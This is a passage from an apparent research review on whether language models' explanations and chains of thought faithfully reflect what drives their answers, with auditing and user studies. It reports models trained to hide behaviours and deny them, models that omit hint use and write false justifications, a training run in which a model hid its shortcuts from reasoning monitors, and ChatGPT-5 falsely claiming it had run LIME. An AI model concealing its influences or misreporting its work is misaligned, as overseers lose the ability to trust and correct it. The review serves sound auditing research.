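Karvonen and colleagues chose these three tools because they had worked in auditing games. In these games, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and an investigator who doesn't know what it is tries to find it. The tools are useful if they help the investigator succeed more often. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes an earlier game in which teams found a model's hidden objective using several techniques, including sparse autoencoders.

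In the largest set of games, tools that read or alter activations helped an AI investigator with some models but not others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. The investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses. The tools raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Activation oracles were among the more useful tools, while sparse autoencoders helped very little.

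The best tool had a second language model write many passages for the target to continue, without using activations. It raised the overall success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. Karvonen and colleagues cite this study among those in which activation tools gave "clear uplift", which somewhat overstates the result.

They offer a good explanation for the remaining difference. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave traces unrelated to the current prompt. If a model has been trained to hide a secret word, an investigator can look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. In the randomNum case, the cause was among many visible details, and the difficulty was working out which of them mattered.

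Success in a game may also depend on how the researchers implanted the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* reports that activation oracles performed very differently on models that showed the same behaviour equally strongly but learned it through different training methods. An auditor trying to explain a fault that nobody implanted should give little weight to a tool's record in such games.

One defence of the tools is that they suggest hypotheses, which an auditor then tests by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined this defence using four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at its cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases is a small sample, but the results suggest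 that choosing between hypotheses is often harder than thinking of them.

### Training models to be more predictable

If prediction is a fair test of an explanation, developers can also train models to do better at it. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's claims to train two Qwen models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially on new cases, predicting about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. They also improved on tests with hints planted in the prompt, although the training data hadn't targeted them.

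The models didn't seem to be introspecting. A Llama model trained on the same data about a small Qwen model predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong, so they misled strong observers, though they helped weak ones.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained the chain of thought. In most of their experiments, they planted a hint in a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and had an observer read the model's reasoning and predict what the model would answer without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence accurately, making up to ten attempts. Training then favoured reasoning that led to correct predictions and discouraged the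 rest.

On general-knowledge questions, this training improved the observer's score by about 35 points. The score combines how often the observer correctly identifies hints that changed the answer and hints that didn't. On a logic dataset, the share of influential hints the observer detected rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. After training, one model wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's opinion, and then did so.

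The gains were narrow, however. They extended to new kinds of hint in favour of an answer, but barely to hints against one, where the score rose only from 53% to 57%. With more varied counterfactuals, such as questions about a different object, training improved prediction by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, even this gain arose because the answers had become easier to predict without the reasoning. Hase and Potts found that training on hints did not improve results on varied questions, or vice versa. The models may have learned to acknowledge a familiar type of influence rather than to describe their reasoning in general.

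### Does good prediction mean the explanation is true?

The main objection to all these tests is that an explanation can help people predict what a model does without correctly describing how the model does it. Someone who had never learned to add could use Claude's claim that it carries the 1 to predict its answers to other sums. The explanation would get a high NSG with that observer, even though Anthropic's researchers found no carrying inside the model.

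Hong and Roth accept the point and don't claim that explanations that help with prediction are faithful. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour, so their definition doesn't cover the internal computation.

Mayne and colleagues reply that people mainly use explanations to learn how a model will behave on similar inputs. The refused loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would get her the loan. If the explanation predicts that correctly, she doesn't need to know which components of the model use her postcode. This reply works for her if the auditor tested the change she is considering. An explanation that predicts the effects of other changes accurately on average could still be wrong about hers.

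The reply works less well for an auditor who has to judge how a model will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Two computations can agree on every ordinary input and differ on rare ones. A model that carries the 1 might sometimes fail to carry it, while a model that computes the rough size and the last digit separately might get the last digit right and the size wrong. Testing the sums Claude gets wrong could therefore distinguish the two accounts, but only an auditor who already had both in mind would know to look there. Mayne and colleagues also leave open whether their results would hold for a model with a reason to misreport its reasoning.

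Accurate prediction is direct evidence for a claim such as "a higher income would lead to approval". It is much weaker evidence for a claim about the steps inside the model, which still has to be tested by intervening on those steps. If an explanation clearly implies approval but the model reliably refuses, the explanation is wrong about that case. A low average gain in prediction accuracy could also come from an inattentive observer or from changes whose effects were too easy to predict without the explanation.

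## Do a model's stated reasons match what moved its answer?

A written explanation can help people predict a model's behavior even if it misstates what caused the answer, so an auditor also needs tests that compare the explanation with those causes. In one test, the auditor adds something to the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the addition. In the other, the auditor edits the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes to match.

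The two tests measure different properties. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness (whether the text reflects how the model decided) from causal faithfulness (whether the answer depends on the text). An explanation written after the answer can have only the explanatory kind. A chain of thought, however, can affect the answer without reflecting how the model decided. For example, if a stray remark on the application leads the bank's model to write a slanted case for refusal, that text may well cause the refusal without mentioning the remark.

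### Why counting mentions is not enough

In one example, Siegel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 72B a text in which an older man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and asked whether it followed that the man was outdoors. The model answered with near certainty that the text didn't settle the question. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the model gave a 93.8% probability to the man being outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of the word "greyish", which had changed the answer.

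Each insertion has one of four outcomes, depending on whether it changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The table gives invented results for two models, each tested with 100 insertions.

| Outcome | Model that repeats most of its input | Model that mentions selectively |
|---|---|---|
| A: changed the answer, mentioned | 18 | 14 |
| B: changed the answer, not mentioned | 2 | 6 |
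| C: no change, mentioned | 72 | 8 |
| D: no change, not mentioned | 8 | 72 |
| Share of influential insertions mentioned, A / (A + B) | 90% | 70% |
| Correlation between influence and mention | 0 | 0.58 |

The original version of the test used only the first two outcomes, so the first model would win. But it mentions 90% of insertions whether or not they matter, and its explanations therefore carry no information about which ones did. The correlational version, phi-CCT, uses all four outcomes:

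phi = (AD − BC) / √((A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D))

A score of 1 means the model mentions exactly the insertions that changed its answer, and 0 means its mentions are unrelated to the insertions' influence. Siegel and colleagues proved that a model can get a perfect score on the simple count even when its mentions are unrelated to influence, while its expected correlation would be zero.

The correlation also has a weakness, because it depends on how often the insertions influence the answer. If a model mentions 70% of influential insertions and 10% of the others, its correlation is 0.61 when half the insertions are influential. When only 2% are, which is more realistic for random words, the correlation drops to 0.27, although the model's explanations are just as selective. An auditor should publish both mention rates beside the correlation. Siegel and colleagues also propose a score, F-AUROC,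 that doesn't depend on the share of insertions that are influential. It combines the two mention rates across prompts that request shorter or longer explanations. They tested 75 models and found that the larger and more capable ones were more faithful on every measure they tried.

### The hint experiments

A random word rarely changes an answer, so many researchers insert a hint instead. In experiments published in April 2025, Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, or invented metadata containing an answer. When a model used the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. For a more worrying group of hints, including one presented as the product of unauthorised access to a system, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19%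 for R1. The flaw in counting mentions can only raise a model's score, so it doesn't explain the low ones.

The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training on hard maths and coding problems made models mention the hint more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most settings they disclosed it less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer.

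Anthropic notes that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without writing out their reasoning, and that harder tasks might force a model to reveal more. Some of the hints also pointed to the right answer, which a model might have reached by itself on a second attempt. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by giving wrong hints on open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without help. If the model then gives the hinted answer, the hint is almost certainly the cause, because the model is unlikely to have guessed that answer by chance.

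Later results vary widely between models. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* reports that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave Anthropic's six types of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The hint type with the lowest rate, 35.5%, presented an answer as the model's own earlier choice.

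So the 2025 figures don't describe reasoning models in general. Even R1's rate is uncertain, because the studies used different cues and different judges to decide what counts as a mention. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that flattered the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed only slightly more often than chance.

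The result also depends on which text the auditor reads. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. He takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. Another explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. The keyword search also counts cases where the model mentioned the hint only to dismiss it. Either way, a loan officer who sees only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements.

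### What a missing mention proves

If adding a hint reliably changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is incomplete for that input. To show this, the auditor has to run the original question several times for comparison and read the explanation for meaning. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel et al., 2026), inserting "secretly" changes a model's view of why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. An explanation saying that Jordan hid the work would be accurate, but a search for the word "secretly" would miss it.

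Even if a model doesn't mention a hint that influenced its answer, its stated reasons may still have played a part. The hint may only have tipped a close decision, as religion may have done in the real loan experiment.

The omission also doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. A model would leave out the same information if it couldn't tell what had influenced it, though Anthropic describes models as hiding their true thought processes. Cheah and colleagues tested this by asking two models with 8 billion parameters whether an inserted word or opinion had changed their answer. Before training, the correlation between the models' replies and the truth was between −0.01 and 0.11, so they could barely tell what had influenced them. Larger models may do better. When a model discusses a hint in its reasoning but leaves it out of the answer, as in Young's study, ignorance can't explain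 the omission.

A model's mention of a hint is also weak evidence that its explanation is faithful. The model might write that a professor favours D and then claim to have confirmed D independently, when it would have chosen B without the hint. A model that acknowledges every planted hint may still omit an influence that nobody planted, such as an applicant's postcode.

### Editing the reasoning

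Suppose the bank's model writes, "Her income is below our threshold, so I should refuse." The auditor changes "below" to "above" and lets the model continue. If it still refuses, the sentence about income probably didn't determine the decision. But the model may instead have checked the edited sentence against the form and corrected the error, as a careful reasoner would. Any test that edits reasoning has to account for this possibility.

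Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, deal with it by requiring a model to acknowledge the correction. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, each paired with a plausible but flawed piece of reasoning that leads to a particular wrong answer. The researchers place this text at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model carry on from there. They count only cases where the planted conclusion differs from the one the model reached by itself. A model is faithful on a problem if it meets two conditions:

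- **Consistency.** In both the original run and the edited run, the reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same conclusion, or the model identifies the specific flaw that made it change course.
- **Causal influence.** The planted text changes the conclusion of the reasoning that follows it, or changes the final answer.

Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the cases failed. The most common fault was inconsistency after the edit. Typically, without explaining why, a model dropped the planted argument or reached a different answer from the one its reasoning supported. Scores ranged from 73.3% for Qwen3 32B to 26.1% for Mistral's Magistral Small. They varied by subject, from 24.2% on code and 28.1% on mathematics to 70.2% on legal questions.

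A low score can reflect good behaviour. A model that spots the planted error, explains it and returns to its original answer fails under the benchmark's formula, because the text didn't change its conclusion. Yet in mathematics, an error usually has to be fixed before the problem can be solved. Han and colleagues found that a lack of causal influence was a less common failure than inconsistency, so this objection doesn't explain most of the result. Still, an auditor should report the two conditions separately, because a correction makes the text misleading only if the model doesn't explain it.

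The training comparison is more useful because it holds the type of model roughly constant. In two small model families, all versions had ordinary training on worked examples, and some then had reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The versions with reinforcement learning scored 46.3% and 50.9%, while those without it scored 60.1% and 61.4%. Han and colleagues suggest that the usual rewards depend on the format and the final answer, so a model isn't penalized when its reasoning doesn't lead to its answer. Accuracy can't replace the test either, because its correlation with faithfulness was 0.09 after they controlled for model and task, which is indistinguishable from zero.

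### When a rule fixes the right answer

*Breaking the Chain*, by Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), uses tasks that leave little doubt about how an edit should change the answer. In each task, the model first fills in a structure, such as a checklist, and a fixed rule then determines the answer. In the chemistry task, for example, the model marks each item in a grading rubric true or false, and the grade is the sum of the weights of the true items. If three items have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and the model marks them all true, the grade has to be 6. If the researchers then change the second item to false, the grade has to be 4.

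They calculated how often the model's answer matched its own structure before any edit, and how often the answers matched both before and after the edit. On three of the four tasks, the second rate was about 20 percentage points lower on average across 12 models. The largest gap was for Qwen3 235B on a task of tracing a short program line by line. Its answer matched its own trace 74% of the time before the edit, but the answers matched both before and after only 16% of the time. An auditor who checked only whether the unedited trace and answer agreed would have been badly misled.

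Somov and colleagues also replaced faulty structures with correct ones. In most cases, models followed these corrections less than they followed planted errors. If models had ignored altered traces because they could work out the true output from the program and its input, they should have followed corrections more. The result counts against that explanation, although the comparison isn't quite fair, because corrections are only possible on problems where the model's structure was wrong, and those are probably harder.

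Some of the failures occurred because the models misapplied the rule, not because they ignored the structure. When the models passed the structure to an external tool that calculated the answer, the gap largely disappeared. Stronger instructions helped only a little. If a bank's staff can correct the model's checklist before the model decides, the bank should compute the decision from the corrected checklist with ordinary software, because it can't rely on the model to take the correction into account.

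### Shared concepts and causal dependence

Another approach compares a model's internal states when it answers directly with its states when it answers after reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a sparse autoencoder to list the features active at the point of answering in each case. Many features were active in both. The overlap suggests that the written reasoning draws on the same concepts as the direct answer, but it is only a correlation, so they removed the shared features and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

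Overlap and causal effect were nearly independent across cases. Of the cases with above-average overlap, 54% had an above-average causal effect, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The shared features still mattered as a group, since removing them lowered the answer's probability far more than removing the same number of other active features.

This is good evidence against using overlap as a fidelity score, but the causal measure does not adequately test the text either. It shows that the answer depends on certain features, not that the sentences describe them correctly. In a case study, Wang and colleagues found that some causally important features had no counterpart in the written reasoning. They also used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning, where the text was least likely to be needed.

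### Training text and behaviour together, or apart

Researchers can use the four outcomes of the insertion test as a training signal. Cheah and colleagues rewarded models for mentioning an insertion if it had changed their answer and for leaving it out if it hadn't. They used equal numbers of both cases, so always mentioning the insertion earned no more than never mentioning it. For inserted opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the correlation rose from near zero to 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.61 for Qwen3 8B. For random words, it rose to 0.54 and 0.40. The improvement carried over to question sets held out of training, where the best score was 0.69.

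The gain from training barely carried over to new kinds of influence. Llama, trained on random words, scored 0.18 on inserted opinions, and the other combinations showed no comparable transfer. Hase and Potts's training had similar limits. The labels may also have become outdated, because Cheah and colleagues recorded only once, before training, which insertions changed the answer, and the model's decisions may have shifted afterwards. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from decisions shifting towards the old labels rather than from better explanations.

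They also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became much better at this, but still gave generic reasons when asked for an explanation. Knowing about an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills. The exact effect sizes may be unreliable, because the paper reports identical scores for the two kinds of training on inserted opinions, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

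A reward can also push text and behaviour apart. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

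| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts in its reasoning, so the 61% fall doesn't mean that 61% of them went unmentioned.

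This was a small run and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run without the penalty, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An auditor should ask the developer whether any reward or penalty depended on the chain of thought. If one did, reasoning that looks clean is weaker evidence. Even without such a penalty, the reasoning may leave out what moved the answer. In Anthropic's experiment, the rewards favoured the hinted answers, and the models still rarely admitted to using the hints.

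### Reasoning that is never written down

Both kinds of test start from text, so they can show that the written reasons leave something out but can't identify what it is. If the bank's model reaches a refusal before it writes anything, editing its reasoning may have no effect. The auditor would learn that the text didn't cause the refusal, but not what did. A hint test has the same limit because it covers only the influences someone thought to insert.

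An auditor can estimate how serious the problem is by having the model answer without writing any reasoning. In Somov and colleagues' fact-checking task, the models averaged 82% accuracy without a checklist, so they could often bypass it, and the gap after edits was large. The strongest models had much smaller gaps on the chemistry task, where a model has to add up the rubric items to get the grade. Written reasons are therefore most informative on tasks that a model can't do without them. A model can probably decide a loan from a one-page form without writing reasons, so the auditor would have to change the form or the model's internal states to find out what drove the decision.

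## How is plausibility measured, and does it track fidelity?

An auditor can measure an explanation's plausibility without running the model. She can compare the explanation with reasons people have given, ask people or language models to rate it, or see what people decide after reading it. If plausibility reliably tracked fidelity, these tests could replace many interventions. Few studies have measured both properties, and their results seem at first to conflict.

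### Overlap with human-marked evidence

Some datasets, including those in ERASER, record which words annotators marked as the evidence for each answer. If E is the set of words that an explanation picks out and H is the set that the annotators marked, the usual score is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (number of words in both E and H) / (number of words in at least one of them)

Suppose an annotator marks all three adjectives in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", and the explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". Two words are in both sets and three are in at least one, so the IoU is 2/3. An explanation that highlights "a" and "movie" scores 0.

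The score depends partly on length. If the annotator marks one word and the explanation must contain four, the IoU can't exceed 1/4. The score also depends on the annotator. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that people explain the same decision differently, especially on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, and recommend accepting several valid explanations. If one loan officer marks an applicant's income and another marks her debts, an explanation that cites only her debts would score 0 against the first and 1 against the second.

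IoU measures agreement with the reasons people would have given, not whether readers find the explanation convincing. An explanation that no annotator thought of could still convince everyone who reads it.

### Ratings by people and by language models

Ratings come closer to what plausibility means, but the result depends on what people are asked to rate. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked people to rate explanations from 1 to 5 for understanding, clarity and trust. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) asked people to rate the answer, from "impossible" to "very likely". Some saw only the answer, while others also saw an argument for it, an argument against it, or both. The differences between these ratings show how far an argument moves people, which they might not be able to report. The study found that arguments written by language models swayed both human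 and machine ratings.

Ratings by language models are cheap, but they only predict what people would say. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models and a legal expert judged passages offered as explanations for predicted outcomes of human rights cases. The models' agreement with the expert was at best fair, and that estimate was unreliable because it came from only 30 documents. The models also often disagreed with each other about the same document. Explanations can also mislead model judges. When *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) changed the explanations but kept the answers fixed, the judges' verdicts on the answers shifted.

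### Liking, trusting and judging better

A loan officer can like an explanation, trust it, or make better decisions because of it, and an auditor needs a different measurement for each.

| Effect | What the auditor would measure |
|---|---|
| She likes it | Her rating of its clarity or helpfulness |
| She trusts it | How often she confirms the model's decisions after reading it |
| She judges better | Whether she confirms more of the right decisions and overturns more of the wrong ones |

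An officer who confirms every decision trusts the system completely but isn't exercising judgement. To distinguish trust from judgement, the auditor has to include wrong decisions in the test and count them separately. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes one such measure, error verifiability, which is how well a justification helps people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It cites several earlier studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not the model was right.

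If an explanation improves readers' judgement, that isn't evidence that it is faithful. Faithful explanations also don't always improve judgement. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that an explanation can faithfully describe how a model reached a wrong answer without leading the reader to reject it.

### Comparing explanations within one model

Basu and Chakraborty tested whether plausibility and fidelity were correlated across individual explanations. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and annotators had marked the important words. The researchers measured each explanation's plausibility by its overlap (IoU) with those words, and its fidelity by its ICE win rate, the share of random word sets that it beat. They tested attention and gradient explanations from GPT-2, DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B, with 351 to 493 cases in each of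 the six comparisons. All six correlations were between -0.04 and 0.04.

With about 400 cases per model, the study had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so it can't rule out smaller ones. But even a correlation of 0.14 would mean that IoU accounted for only about 2% of the variation in win rates, far too little for an audit to substitute one score for the other.

There are better reasons for caution. In Basu and Chakraborty's separate tests of different prompts, GPT-2 answered only 31% to 34% of these questions correctly, about as well as guessing among the three possible answers. We have no particular reason to expect a model that can't do a task to rely on the words that people consider important. The win rate for a single short text is also noisy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Still, the other two models gave the same result as GPT-2.

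*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares ways of guiding a model towards the right evidence during training, and measures the plausibility and fidelity of the resulting explanations. Two of the methods could improve both, but they improved fidelity less consistently. Another made the model less vulnerable to misleading shortcuts but could lower the fidelity score. So a developer who trains a model until its explanations look right can't assume that the explanations have become more accurate.

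### Comparing one model with another

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, found a positive relationship. They measured fidelity with activation patching:

1. The model answers a question and then writes an explanation.
2. The researchers replace a few words in the question so that a different answer becomes correct.
3. They run the changed question and patch in activations from the original run, one word position and one layer at a time. The effects on the original answer form a map of which activations mattered to it.
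4. They make a second map in the same way for the text of the explanation.
5. The score is the cosine similarity of the two maps, which runs from −1 to 1. It is high if the same activations contributed to both the answer and the explanation.

GPT-4o rated the plausibility of each explanation on six statements, giving −1, 0 or 1 for each. Across six versions of Google's Gemma 2, models with more plausible explanations tended to have higher fidelity scores. The relationship held on two tasks and was stronger for recognising illogical statements, where the average fidelity score rose from −0.06 for the smallest model without instruction training to 0.51 for the largest model with it.

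Yeo and colleagues urge caution because the sample is small. Capability is also an obvious confounder, since the same two models got 52% and 95% of the answers right. A stronger model may score higher on both measures without either property causing the other.

The plausibility score also includes a rating of fidelity, which is a problem. One of the six statements is that the explanation accurately reflects the AI model's decision-making. GPT-4o received the question, the answer, the explanation and some reference explanations, but nothing from inside the model, so its fidelity rating was a guess based on how the explanation appeared.

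The patching score is also incomplete, because it compares the causes of the decision and the explanation without checking what the explanation claims. If the bank's model refuses an applicant because of her postcode and then writes that her income was too low, the postcode activations may cause both the refusal and the text. The two maps would look alike, and the false explanation could score well.

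The positive result doesn't contradict Basu and Chakraborty's, because one study compares different models and the other compares explanations from the same model. Stronger models may produce explanations that are both more plausible and more faithful, as the *LExT* rankings of medical models also suggested, while the most convincing explanations from any one model are no more faithful than the rest. An auditor usually has one model and needs to know whether to believe a particular explanation, so the relevant comparison is the one within a model, which showed no relationship between plausibility and fidelity.

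### A study with half the comparison

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) reports "a substantial gap between plausibility and causal relevance". Entity resolution means deciding whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B did this on ten datasets, scored the importance of each part of the records, and proposed a change that would reverse their own answer.

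The models' self-explanations were less faithful than those from dedicated methods. The researchers checked the importance scores with an erasure test, which measures how well the model still performs after parts of the input are erased, so lower is better. For whole fields, such as a camera's model name, the self-explanations scored between 0.15 and 0.32, while methods that estimate importance by changing the input scored below 0.1. When the models proposed changes that would reverse their answers, the changes worked 63% to 81% of the time, compared with 82% to 100% for the dedicated methods. One of those methods, CERTA, scored 100%, but it builds its examples by altering a record until the answer changes, so a high score was almost guaranteed.

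Under two of the three prompts, the importance scores for Claude were also much less faithful when its answer was wrong, which is when someone investigating an error most needs an accurate explanation.

Teofili and colleagues describe the explanations as fluent, but they didn't ask anyone to rate their plausibility. Their study shows that self-explanations on this task are often unfaithful, but it can't show whether the more plausible ones were more or less faithful than the others.

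When the researchers asked the models how they had calculated their importance scores, ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, a method that fits a simple model to many altered inputs, and cited the formulas. It had not run LIME, and in several responses it admitted that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders". A reader who knows LIME might well find this false account more persuasive than Claude's because of the formulas. Claude described a rough rule of thumb and said it had not run the full algorithm.

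### Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations affect people who can't easily check the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates and showed them hard physics, chemistry and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus of 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

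- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning
- the answer with a summary of that reasoning
- the answer with an argument that it was correct
- the answer with arguments for and against it

A second model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after seeing only the problem and R1's answer. In the table, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and all figures are percentages.

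| Condition | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3 | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 | 47.3 |
| Full reasoning | 64.5 | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 41.9 |
| Summary | 58.5 | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 | 43.6 |
| Argument for | 66.0 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3 | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 | 40.9 |

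Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and increase false trust. But by their own measure, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people who knew little about the subject couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when they saw only the answer. That may be true, but it would mean the explanations helped people tell them apart.

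The share of wrong answers accepted fits the conclusion a little better. The one-sided argument raised that share from 54.2% to 58.0%. False trust still fell because acceptance of right answers rose much more, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of all accepted answers. The full reasoning barely changed acceptance of wrong answers but raised acceptance of right ones by nearly 15 points, so it seems to have been informative as well as persuasive. In Palod and colleagues' table, both the summary and the arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, though the summary had smaller effects. They describe only the arguments for and against as doing both.

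Most of these differences are too small to support firm conclusions. Each acceptance rate for right or wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements from 25 people, so a gap of seven points could easily arise by chance. The main analysis reports no significance tests.

The helpfulness ratings bear more directly on plausibility and fidelity. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83.0% of the time for the one-sided argument and 56.5% of the time for R1's own reasoning. Yet the argument came from a different model that had no information about how R1 had worked. R1's reasoning may not be fully faithful, but it has a stronger claim to describe the process because R1 wrote it before giving the answer.

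Participants also accepted more of R1's answers when they found its reasoning helpful (86.7%) than when they didn't (35.6%), but they judged fewer of them correctly (55.8% versus 66.7%). This doesn't prove that liking the reasoning made them less careful, because people may call reasoning helpful when they already agree with its conclusion.

### Why arguments for and against did better

For the one-sided argument, DeepSeek V3 was instructed to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was. A capable model can write such an argument for almost any answer, so having one doesn't help the reader judge whether the answer is correct. The reader has to look for flaws in the argument, and Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who would struggle to find them.

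An argument against the answer can differ more between the two cases, because a critic of a wrong answer has a real mistake to find, while a critic of a right answer has to resort to mistakes that someone might have made. In the study's published example, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The argument for the answer goes through the calculation, while the argument against it consists of warnings that the symmetry rule "might be misapplied" and that a sign error would give a different result. A reader may notice that these warnings don't identify an actual error, even without being able to solve the integral.

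People who saw both arguments accepted the same share of answers overall as people who saw none, 57.3%. But they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which suggests that the second argument didn't help simply by making them more suspicious. Palod and colleagues compare the arrangement to peer review, in which reviewers set out a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else weighs them.

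However, when participants said they couldn't solve a problem, R1's full reasoning did slightly better than the two arguments (58.9% accuracy against 56.7%, and 43.9% false trust against 45.9%). DeepSeek V3 also wrote both arguments without seeing how R1 had worked on the problem, so they may help people judge an answer without revealing anything about what produced it.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

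In three experiments with university students, Cohen and colleagues found that the value of an explanation depends on the task. In the first, 27 students tried to work out the missing panels in visual patterns. Their accuracy was 37.0% unaided, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. The explanation did not improve accuracy, but average confidence rose only at this step, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

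The other two experiments compared forms of support, with 20 people in each condition and an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. The researchers counted how often people caught an error, which meant rejecting the AI's wrong answer and choosing the right one. On visual puzzles, people caught 16.2% of errors when they saw a language model's explanation and 37.5% when they saw the model's probability for each option. But on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, they caught 47.5% of errors with the explanation, 35.0% with probabilities and 27.5% with the AI's answer alone.

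The first version of the paper presented the puzzle result as firm evidence that fluent explanations hide errors. It gave a p-value below 0.001, but with the same test statistic as for overall accuracy. The revised version describes the puzzle differences in error-catching as not statistically significant. With 20 people and four wrong answers each, the two rates correspond to 13 and 30 errors caught out of 80. The gap may well be real, but confirming it would take a larger study. The first version also repeats the accuracy statistic for error-catching on the LSAT, so the significance of that result is unclear.

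The revised paper has a milder title and conclusion. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* concludes that no single kind of support was consistently best. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem, whereas someone solving a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes. They also note that the LSAT model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which would make its probabilities a poor warning of mistakes. The experiments differed in task, model and explanations, so they can't separate these possible causes.

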